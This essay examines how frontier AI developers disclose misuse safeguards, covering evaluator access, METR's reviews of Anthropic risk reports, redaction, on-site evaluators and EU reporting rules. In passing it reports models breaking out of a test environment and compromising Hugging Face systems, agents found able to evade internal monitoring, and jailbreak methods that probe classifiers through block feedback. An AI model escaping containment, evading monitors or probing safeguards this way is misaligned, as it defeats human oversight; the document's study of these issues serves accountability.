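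In 2025 AISI published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, which is mainly for developers and sets out five steps for them to take: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards in a plan, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify the conclusion that all this is enough. System cards most often omit the first step. Whether a catch rate of 84% is good depends on what was required, and a developer that hasn't written the requirement down can decide afterwards that whatever it measured was adequate.

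The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". For safeguards, this should mean that evaluators can see a classifier working when they are testing it and can have it switched off when they are testing the model's ability. The clause leaves the evaluator and the developer to agree on what is sufficient, but the evaluator has no reason to raise a safeguard that the developer hasn't mentioned.

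### Access levels

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to be more concrete. They separate three things that people tend to lump together as "access": what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They then combine these into three levels. (They are unrelated to the AI Assurance Levels for audits.)

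| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests, read answers | Minimal | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some view of the internals, such as the probabilities of each word | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full view of the internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

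Information about safeguards is in the third column. Charnock and colleagues think it helps evaluators interpret their results, find blind spots and check a company's claims. They also point out that a public product's guardrails and usage limits can make test results unreliable.

The time evaluators get with a model varies as widely as their access to it, from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with so little time will probably just run the tests they already have and not investigate if a tenth of the answers come back empty.

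The ladder is a slightly awkward fit for safeguards. As Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, a black-box evaluator can measure ability quite well if given a helpful-only model with the classifiers off. But an evaluator with full access to the weights can't estimate residual risk without being told about the product's classifiers, because the classifiers aren't in the weights. White-box access does add independence, since an evaluator who can retrain the model can remove its refusals without relying on the developer's helpful-only version. An evaluator negotiating terms would do better to ask for a position on each of the three scales than for a level.

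### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Most of the safeguards discussed so far apply to customers' use of a model. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also covers models at work inside the company, and the danger that one of them might pursue goals nobody gave it. Over more than sixty pages, Anthropic argues in eight claims that this is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. One claim is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others are that its tests probably haven't missed severe misalignment and that, if they have, controls would limit the damage.

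An appendix describes those controls, which include automated scans of the models' past activity, closed environments for training and testing, classifiers that block some actions, and reviews of proposed code changes. Anthropic doesn't rely heavily on them. It considers catastrophic harm from hidden and pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section's argument on behalf of METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

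METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, but its reasons were rather different from Anthropic's. METR relied mostly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

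Reporting only that METR agreed would therefore leave out the most useful part of the review, which is why it agreed. If the risk is low because the safeguards are strong, it may stay low as models improve, so long as the safeguards improve too, but if it is low because the models aren't yet capable enough, the reassurance weakens with every release. On misuse, Anthropic had moved from arguing that its models can't do harm to arguing that safeguards prevent it. On misalignment, METR was willing to accept mainly the argument that the models aren't capable enough to do harm.

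Earlier, in May, METR (2026) had also agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, but it rejected much of the case in Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence there didn't establish the conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR based its own view partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

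### How redaction flattered a safeguard

In the October review, METR also reported that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its internal report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Public readers knew about this safeguard but lacked evidence of its flaws, whereas under-reporting elsewhere has usually meant that readers didn't know a safeguard existed.

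No one at Anthropic need have intended this. Redaction for security tends to remove unfavourable evidence, because a detailed example of a monitor missing something is also a set of instructions for getting past it. An example of the monitor working is much safer to print. Suppose a company tries 20 times to slip a forbidden action past its own monitor, which catches 14. If the company publishes the 14 successes and cuts five of the six failures as too sensitive, the reader sees a monitor that caught 14 out of 15, or 93%, when the true rate was 70%. (These numbers are invented, and METR didn't publish the real examples.)

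The company could avoid most of the distortion by publishing the count and withholding only the methods. An attacker would learn very little from "The monitor missed six of 20 attempts."

Anthropic's August report has a section on the scope of its redactions, and the company changed its redaction policy at about the same time. According to a news summary carried by the investment platform Webull, Anthropic must now disclose any redactions in its public risk reports and may divide the review of the unredacted text among several outside reviewers. The disclosure rule is an improvement, but readers learn only that something is missing, not whether the missing passage would make them more or less worried. METR's comment on the monitoring gave readers that information in one sentence, without revealing any of the examples.

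The second rule could make such comments rarer. If one reviewer sees the biology section and another sees the monitoring appendix, neither may notice that a claim in one depends on a weakness described in the other. The Next Web reports that the August document also contains a redacted incident. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had gained the power to demand an outside review of these reports but hadn't used it when the article appeared.

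Another comparison, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), followed in November and covered how Anthropic described the pace of its research in the public and private versions of the August report. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In private, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but most readers would have guessed a figure some way below 1.97.

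The difference mattered because of where Anthropic had set its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The assessment reports at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

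Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. It also notes that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

A redaction statement can also reassure readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. This gives readers a specific claim about what was withheld, though they still have to trust METR that it is accurate.

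Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Financial auditors can work in private because everyone agrees on what correct accounts look like, but research on whether AI systems might escape human control has no settled methods. In Cotra's view, companies also don't yet make structured claims that someone could cleanly verify. Two competent reviewers could therefore read the same secret evidence and disagree, and nobody outside could tell which was right. This objection to private review seems strongest for misalignment. Whether a biology classifier was running on a given date is a factual question that a reviewer can settle in private without much loss.

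### Evaluators inside the company

Even an unredacted report shows a reviewer only what its writers knew and thought to include. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues for also giving independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually in the developer's own offices. Nuclear plants, banks and meat processors already accept on-site inspectors.

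They argue that some safeguards are nearly impossible to judge from outside because they depend on live systems. A document can describe a monitor, but only someone with access to the infrastructure can check which of the company's AI agents the monitor covers, whether anyone reads its alerts, and what happens after that. Working on site also lets evaluators follow up on unexpected findings, and it can be more secure than sending sensitive files elsewhere.

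The early trials were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had broken out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

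In a separate three-week exercise at OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood found several ways for an internal agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the exercise began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Testing through an API could not have revealed the unmonitored runs, which were the same sort of gap as Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats. METR published the findings in October. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs for its most capable models. It says that it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this.

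Sometimes an evaluator's request is enough to uncover an incident the developer missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where Claude had reached real computer systems, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff were later assembling material for METR when they found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

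Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a developer who denies a request explain why. They want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Serious problems would go to the board or a similar body and, if that failed, to a government agency. They also discuss the option of unannounced visits, which would make it harder for a developer to pass by behaving well only during the test, as Volkswagen did.

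In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

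Six people can't check everything at a company of that size, and evaluators who spend months among a developer's staff may come to see things as the staff do. The proposals so far also focus on the developer's internal use of AI. Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to cover more, but for now an embedded team might know a lot about how Anthropic monitors its own agents but little about whether the biology classifier works the same way on every cloud service.

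### Detecting a change from outside

Evaluators without special access can still look for statistical traces of an undisclosed change. Researchers developed the methods for a related problem, which is helping customers detect whether a company that sells access to a model has quietly substituted a cheaper one or compressed the original to save money.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and measures how similar the answers are. Call answers from the trusted copy x and answers from the API y, and let k be a score for the similarity of two pieces of text. The test statistic is:

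MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The first two terms are the average similarity between answers from the same source, and the last is the average similarity between answers from different sources. If both sources are the same model, answers are equally similar in all three comparisons and the result is close to zero. A result well above what chance would produce means that the sources differ.

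A simple version of the test, using an average of only ten answers per prompt, had a median 77.4% chance of detecting various changes the researchers made deliberately. They then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 were serving something measurably different from the weights Meta had released.

Hidden safeguards are harder to detect when evaluators have no trusted copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can download Llama for this purpose, but nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of Fable 5. An evaluator can save the model's answers from one month and compare them with the next month's, which might reveal a safeguard that the developer added or retuned in between, but not one that was there from the start. Even if the answers differ, the cause could be a new system prompt, a software bug or compression.

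Rare safeguards are harder still to detect. Fable 5's original silent safeguard affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, so a tester who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have had about a 26% chance of triggering it at least once. With 10,000 requests, the chance would have risen to 95%, but the tester could have expected only three altered answers, which would have been easy to miss among the other 9,997.

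The sensible approach is to test only the subject one suspects. Suppose a model used to complete 60% of a set of AI research tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to a rate p, at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs roughly this many runs before the change and the same number after it:

n ≈ 7.84 × [0.6 × 0.4 + p(1 − p)] / (0.6 − p)²

n is about 380 for a drop to 50% and about 9,500 for a drop to 58%. Anyone without a very large budget could therefore fail to notice that a developer had slightly weakened its model, especially if each task takes the model several hours.

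Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well tests can detect a provider that secretly substitutes another model and tries not to be caught. The provider might swap the model for only a random share of requests, or recognise well-known benchmark questions and send those to the real model. Tests that rely on text alone did poorly against subtle or adaptive substitution. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each word works better, but many APIs don't reveal them. The paper also discusses secure hardware that could produce a cryptographic proof of which model ran. Such a proof would show that the weights hadn't changed, but it wouldn't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which have the same weights. To show which safeguards were on, it would also have to cover the software around the model, and the developer would still have to explain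 what that software does.

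## The arguments for withholding details of safeguards

Developers have real reasons to withhold some details of the safeguards around a model. Attackers, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can all use a detailed description. Developers can also argue that readers don't need the details, because one good proof of safety is enough or because only the finished product matters.

### Security

When Anthropic made Fable 5's silent safeguard visible in June 2026, it explained why it had wanted silence. People can probe a visible safeguard, it said in a statement that Willison reproduces, so a visible one has to be robust, and that takes time. Spelled out, the argument runs:

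1. When a safeguard visibly blocks a request, an attacker learns that this wording failed and can try another.
2. If the safeguard gives no sign, the attacker doesn't learn this and has more trouble getting past it.
3. A developer that worries less about attackers can draw the line closer to the dangerous requests and interfere with fewer harmless ones.
4. A silent safeguard is therefore both more secure and less of a nuisance.

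There is good evidence that feedback helps attackers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on whether a classifier flags it. The method has produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. Mowshowitz calls a visible block an "oracle" for attackers. He quotes a user who said Fable 5 would help with his research as long as he mentioned safety every six words and never wrote "improve". The user was probably joking, but an attacker could seriously try the same thing.

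Suppose a request contains 16 passages and one of them triggers the classifier. If the safeguard visibly blocks requests, an attacker can find that passage in four tries by sending half of the remaining candidates each time. If it silently lowers the model's success rate from 60% to 50% instead, each try becomes a comparison that needs about 380 runs in each of the two groups, by the earlier formula for detecting such a drop.

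But this works only if the safeguard has a small effect. A developer can silently prevent a sixth of an attacker's successes and probably go undetected. If the safeguard prevents two-thirds of them, cutting the success rate from 60% to 20%, an afternoon of testing with about 20 runs on each side is enough to notice.

Two commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about whether attackers would recognise weakened answers. One expected a Chinese lab to learn the pattern within hours and then treat a weakened answer exactly like a refusal. The other doubted that someone who had never seen the model's best work on AI research would recognise a weakened version of it. That's a fair reply, because an attacker can compare success rates only if they know the original rate was 60%.

 

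An attacker can get a rough baseline, though, by trying neighbouring tasks or by running the same ones on Opus 4.8.

Honest evaluators with ordinary accounts need as many runs as attackers do. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared the secrecy would stop academic researchers from benchmarking the model.

The claim that a narrow safeguard has to be silent looks weaker still, because of what Anthropic did next. By August it had made Fable 5's biology classifier much narrower while keeping every fallback visible. To do this, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. It said that holding the model back until the safeguards were better would have delayed the release by weeks or months. So what silence buys is mostly an earlier launch. (The comparison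 isn't exact, since even the August classifier probably affects far more traffic than the silent safeguard did.)

A developer that doesn't tell users about a safeguard also loses their reports of false positives. Anthropic has a partial substitute in the traffic it stores, which, according to its launch post, also helps it find harmless requests it has blocked. But staff reading a flagged request have to guess what the user was doing, whereas the user could tell them. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it asked for reports of false positives through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps and an appeal form for the API.

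Mowshowitz adds that silent safeguards also do harm by making people suspicious. He thinks a silent safeguard that affects 0.03% of queries but leaves people worrying about 3% of all queries does more harm than a visible one that affects 0.3%.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why, if silence is more secure, Anthropic didn't use it for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do more damage. One possible answer is that a silently weakened model might report no flaws in a hospital's software, and the hospital's security team would believe it. That would be a good reason for visible blocks in cybersecurity, but a bad answer can also mislead a researcher.

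### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Enemies usually learn how a system works, and an army can change a key much faster than it can replace a machine. An AI developer that followed this principle would assume that attackers already know its classifiers exist and roughly what they cover.

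No classifier is likely to meet the principle in full. Stealing a good cipher machine without the key hardly helps anyone read a message, but someone who steals a classifier can test millions of prompts on it, with no risk of a ban, until one gets through. The classifier's weights, threshold and exact rules are the nearest thing it has to a key, so a developer has good reason to keep them secret.

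| What the developer discloses | Use to an evaluator | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard exists and what it covers | Knowing which test results it may affect | Little, since attackers will assume it |
| How often it fails, and against how much effort | Estimating residual risk | A rough idea of the work involved |
| Whether it fired on a particular request | Telling a block from a failure | Feedback for the next attempt |
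| Its weights, threshold and exact rules | Looking for gaps | A way to practise unobserved |

Anthropic's June argument was about the third row. The company had already disclosed in its system card that the silent safeguard existed, so the argument doesn't justify leaving a safeguard out of a report altogether.

Developers can usually publish a safeguard's strength without publishing its settings. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 reports that an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. It also reports that an outside partner tried single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Neither result shows an attacker what to try next. A bad result is riskier to publish because it might draw attackers to the weakest product, but that risk justifies only a short delay while the developer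 fixes the problem.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

The commercial argument is easy to sympathise with:

1. Safeguards cost a lot to build, and a detailed description helps rivals copy them.
2. Every written claim about a safeguard is something a customer, investor or regulator can use against the company if the safeguard fails.
3. The company gains little by publishing, since most readers can't check what it says.
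4. A sensible company therefore publishes no more than it has to.

Trade-secret law generally protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that publishes its classifier's rules gives up that protection. The legal risk also grows as a company gets bigger. Goldman notes that Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before it launched Fable 5, and listed companies risk shareholder lawsuits.

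Economists have a well-known reply to the claim that a company gains little by publishing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed why buyers should be suspicious of a seller who says nothing.

Suppose developers' safeguards score from 0 to 100, with every score equally common. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it or stay silent, but can't lie. If they all stayed silent, readers would assume each had the average score, 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Readers would then assume that the silent ones averaged 25, so everyone above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the developers with the lowest score had nothing to gain by publishing, and readers could take silence as a sign of that score.

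Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that the reasoning breaks down if publishing is costly, for instance because it helps competitors. Let publishing cost the equivalent of k points, and let q be the score at which a developer doesn't care whether it publishes or not. Readers assume that silent developers average q/2, so:

q − k = q/2, which gives q = 2k

Suppose developers' safeguard scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the drawbacks of publishing are equivalent to losing 20 points. Developers scoring above 40 publish, and readers assume that the rest average 20. If the loss is 45 points, only those above 90 publish. At 50 or more, nobody does, so readers can't infer anything about a developer's safeguards from its silence.

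A developer with good safeguards can have an honest reason to withhold details about them. If its safeguards score 80 and publishing the details lowers the score by 20 points, the developer is left with 60, far better than the 20 readers would assume if it stayed silent. But if publishing lowers the score by 45 points, the developer is left with 35, which is worse than the 45 readers would assume in that case if it stayed silent.

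How much a developer loses by publishing depends on what it publishes, however. It might lose 60 points by releasing its exact rules, in which case no developer would release them and readers shouldn't hold that secrecy against anyone. It might lose only 5 by releasing a catch rate, in which case every developer above 10 would publish. A developer that withholds even its catch rate therefore invites the suspicion that the rate is poor.

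Several things weaken this inference in practice. Readers can't hold silence against a developer if they don't know there is a safeguard to ask about. Readers also want different things. A very broad biology classifier would please a regulator but frustrate a biologist, so a company might play it down in a launch post even though it works well. And Chae and colleagues found that popular open-weight models are no better documented than others, which suggests that users may not punish silence much.

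People assumed the worst about Fable 5's silent safeguard. Mowshowitz saw many confident claims that it must affect far more than 0.03% of traffic. Goldman quotes Dean Ball as saying the policy strengthened the case that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable for Anthropic to stop rivals from using its product to build competing models, but says presenting the safeguard purely as a safety measure damaged trust.

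The liability argument mostly supports publishing careful claims rather than publishing nothing. "Our classifier blocks biological misuse" is risky to publish because one failure makes it look false. An accurate test result, such as "On 1 August, this version blocked 97% of these test requests", stays true after a later failure. A lawyer might still prefer to publish nothing, since a court could later ask why the company released a product that missed 3%. But the company would have known about the 3% anyway, and outsiders need that figure to judge the risk.

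### One proof is enough

The sufficiency argument, which lies behind the objection to Bowen and colleagues' call for two kinds of test, starts from the purpose of a safety report:

1. A safety report exists to show that a release is safe.
2. To misuse a model, someone needs both a model that can do the harmful task and safeguards that fail to stop it.
3. Proof that the model can't do the task, or that the safeguards reliably stop it, is therefore enough.
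4. Once a developer has given one such proof, it needn't report the rest.

The proof is hard to fault logically, but it applies to one model in one setting, and readers will rely on it after both have changed.

Details of safeguards that seem reasonable to withhold for one model can matter for later ones. Suppose a model can complete 2% of a set of hazardous tasks and its safeguards block half of those, so users can get it to complete 1%. The developer reports the 2% but not the safeguards. If the next model can complete 60% and has the same safeguards, users can get it to complete 30%. Outsiders could have foreseen this problem if the developer had also reported that its safeguards blocked only half of the tasks.

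Theft is a bigger problem for a developer that relies on its safeguards, because a thief who takes the weights doesn't have to run the classifiers. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic says a highly sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic doesn't think such attackers are prioritising this, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market.

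With made-up numbers, let an attacker succeed 1% of the time against the guarded product and 80% of the time with stolen weights, and suppose there is a 5% chance that the attacker has them:

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 0.05

About four-fifths of that risk comes from theft, so even a perfect demonstration that the product is safe would leave most of the risk unexamined. Distillation raises a similar worry because, as Anthropic pointed out in its launch post, a rival could use it to release a model with some of the same abilities but not the safeguards.

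The developer can also change which customers get which model. Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to run Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and is open to all Claude Enterprise customers, so evidence about Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers doesn't automatically cover those customers. Letting customers retrain a model can also invalidate proof that its safeguards work. When Bowen and colleagues did their survey, Google let customers retrain Gemini 1.5 through its cloud service with no restrictions on the training data, which made the model's refusals trivial to remove.

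A defender of the argument could say the developer should produce a new proof whenever something changes. That works for a new model or product, provided the developer states what its first proof depended on, but not for theft, which the developer may not discover until much later.

Proof that a model lacks an ability holds in many more situations than proof that its safeguards work. It still holds if someone steals the weights or the developer removes a filter, though better prompting or further training might bring out abilities that the tests missed. Developers of the most capable models are the least able to give such proof. In one exercise with Mythos 5, biologists paired with AI specialists took 16 hours to write research plans that expert graders thought would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for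 helping to create novel weapons, but said that this was much less clear than for earlier models.

### Only the product matters

The relevance argument says that readers are asking about the wrong thing:

1. A model can do harm only through a system that somebody runs.
2. The safeguards are part of that system.
3. A test of the whole system therefore already includes whatever the safeguards do.
4. Readers need to know how the system behaves, and can ignore how it is built.

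A car buyer can rely on a crash test without knowing how the crumple zone works. Similarly, a parent deciding whether a teenager should use a chatbot needs to know what it will answer, not whether training or a filter produces its refusals. This argument holds for anyone asking about the current behaviour of one product, as long as the test resembles real use and includes attempts by determined attackers.

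This argument fails when there is no single system to test, as with the weights behind Fable 5.1. It also fails for questions that aren't about the current product, such as how fast AI research is advancing inside a company or what someone could do with a stolen model. Anthropic evidently accepts this, since it chooses between the guarded and unguarded versions for each test in its system cards and states which one it used.

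Even a reader who cares only about the finished product may need to know its parts, because measuring rare failures from outside takes so many trials. To be 95% confident that a system lets through fewer than one dangerous request in a million, an evaluator needs about three million trials without a failure. Only an evaluator who knows that the system has two backup classifiers can test them separately, and about 3,000 trials of each without a miss would show with the same confidence that each misses fewer than one in a thousand. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss fewer than one in a million. The evaluator can check whether the misses are related by trying requests that get past one classifier on the other.

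### Public, evaluators and regulators

The security argument justifies keeping exact rules, thresholds, classifier weights and working jailbreaks from the public. It doesn't justify hiding that a safeguard exists, and only occasionally justifies hiding how well it works. Whether to notify users is less clear, but Anthropic's experience suggests that not notifying them does more harm than good.

The same argument is much weaker as a reason to withhold details from evaluators and regulators, who aren't trying to get around the safeguards. Anthropic seems to agree, at least about governments. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it promised selected US government partners early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards. It also said it would share the safeguards it builds in response to serious jailbreaks for independent testing.

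Some risk remains, because any organisation that holds a secret can leak it. If each of ten evaluators had a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%. That is a good reason to limit the number of copies, or to let evaluators inspect the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, but not to withhold a list of safeguards or the dates when they were running.

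Commercial secrecy justifies withholding designs from the public and from competitors, but a company can share a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement and still protect it. Bowen and colleagues recommend sending full methods and results to government institutes in confidence and having the institutes write public summaries. Fear of liability is a weaker reason for withholding details from a regulator, because a regulator's job includes checking whether the company's claims are true.

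If the sufficiency and relevance arguments were right, the missing details would be useful to nobody, and withholding them from everyone would be justified. The arguments are close to right for a weak model that demonstrably can't do serious harm, and a regulator could reasonably accept a short report on such a model. But both arguments fail when a developer relies on safeguards to make a model safe. Evaluators and regulators then need to know what those safeguards are, how well they work and where they are switched off.

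## What laws and reporting standards require

The European Union and California have rules on what developers must disclose about frontier models, and New York's rules take effect in January 2027. The European rules are much more specific about safeguards. California's rules mostly require a company to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk and to be truthful about whether it follows that plan.

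### The European model report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale. Under Article 55, they must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) do so in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can choose to sign. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way, and following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance even for signatories.

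Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The Code's term for safeguards is "safety mitigations", and the report has to include:

- all the safeguards in place, their limitations, and why they are robust enough, including against jailbreaks and retraining
- each version of the model on the market or in use, and how its safeguards differ from those of other versions
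- a comparison of the risk with safeguards and the risk from the model at its full ability
- the results of every relevant evaluation, with the methods used to draw out the model's abilities and a comparison of scores across versions and test settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the system prompt and the topics the model should refuse
- the conditions under which the developer's case for releasing the model would no longer hold

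A developer that fully met these requirements would avoid most of the under-reporting described so far. The second item applies to models "used" as well as sold, so a company whose contractors worked with an unfiltered version would have to report the difference. The third is a comparison of inherent and residual risk, much like the one Bowen and colleagues called for. But the Code lets developers express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers. A regulator who reads that a risk is critical without safeguards and moderate with them can't work out how much the safeguards block.

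The list of safeguards can also arrive late. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can delay the full report by up to 15 business days and send an interim one first. The interim report must justify the release, but it doesn't have to list the safeguards. Fable 5's silent safeguard lasted two days, so a developer could add one like it at launch and remove it before the full report was due.

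### Updates and redactions

The complete text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* requires a developer to update its model report when it learns of anything that materially undermines the case for release. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the update before customers get the changed version. For its most capable models, a developer must also send a new report at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act are unchanged. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

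A retrained classifier could fall outside both rules. A developer might loosen a biology classifier, as Anthropic did in August 2026, and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. It could then argue that it doesn't have to send the AI Office an update, because the case for release still holds and the model itself hasn't changed. The AI Office might disagree, since the Code treats versions with different safeguards as different versions of a model, but it would first have to learn about the change.

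Signatories must also keep a detailed, up-to-date description of their safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release and provide it on request. This may well be the best existing record of a safeguard, but the AI Office gets it only if it asks.

The AI Office receives the model report without redactions, except those that national security law requires, and must keep it confidential. Signatories have to publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and the summary needs to include only "high-level descriptions" of the safeguards. They can remove anything whose publication would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code doesn't require them to mark what they removed.

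### What European evaluators must get

Signatories to the Code usually have to bring in independent evaluators before release. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched properly and found nobody qualified. The evaluators must get adequate access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They must also get enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

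The Code requires that evaluators have the engineering support to find and fix "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". The information they must receive includes the model's specifications, system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate, but not a description of its safeguards. The developer therefore has to tell the AI Office about every classifier but could leave evaluators to infer that one exists from an unusual pattern of blank answers.

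After release, signatories to the Code must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Evaluators with this access could measure the gap between the two versions themselves. The Code lets developers decide how many evaluators are "adequate" and set the selection criteria, so access could be narrow.

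### Enforcement since August 2026

Most of these duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can now request information or access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the same page, it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve.

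The AI Office soon used its formal powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for the developers of the riskiest models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, thought the title "Simple request for information" made the requests sound less serious than they were. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies.

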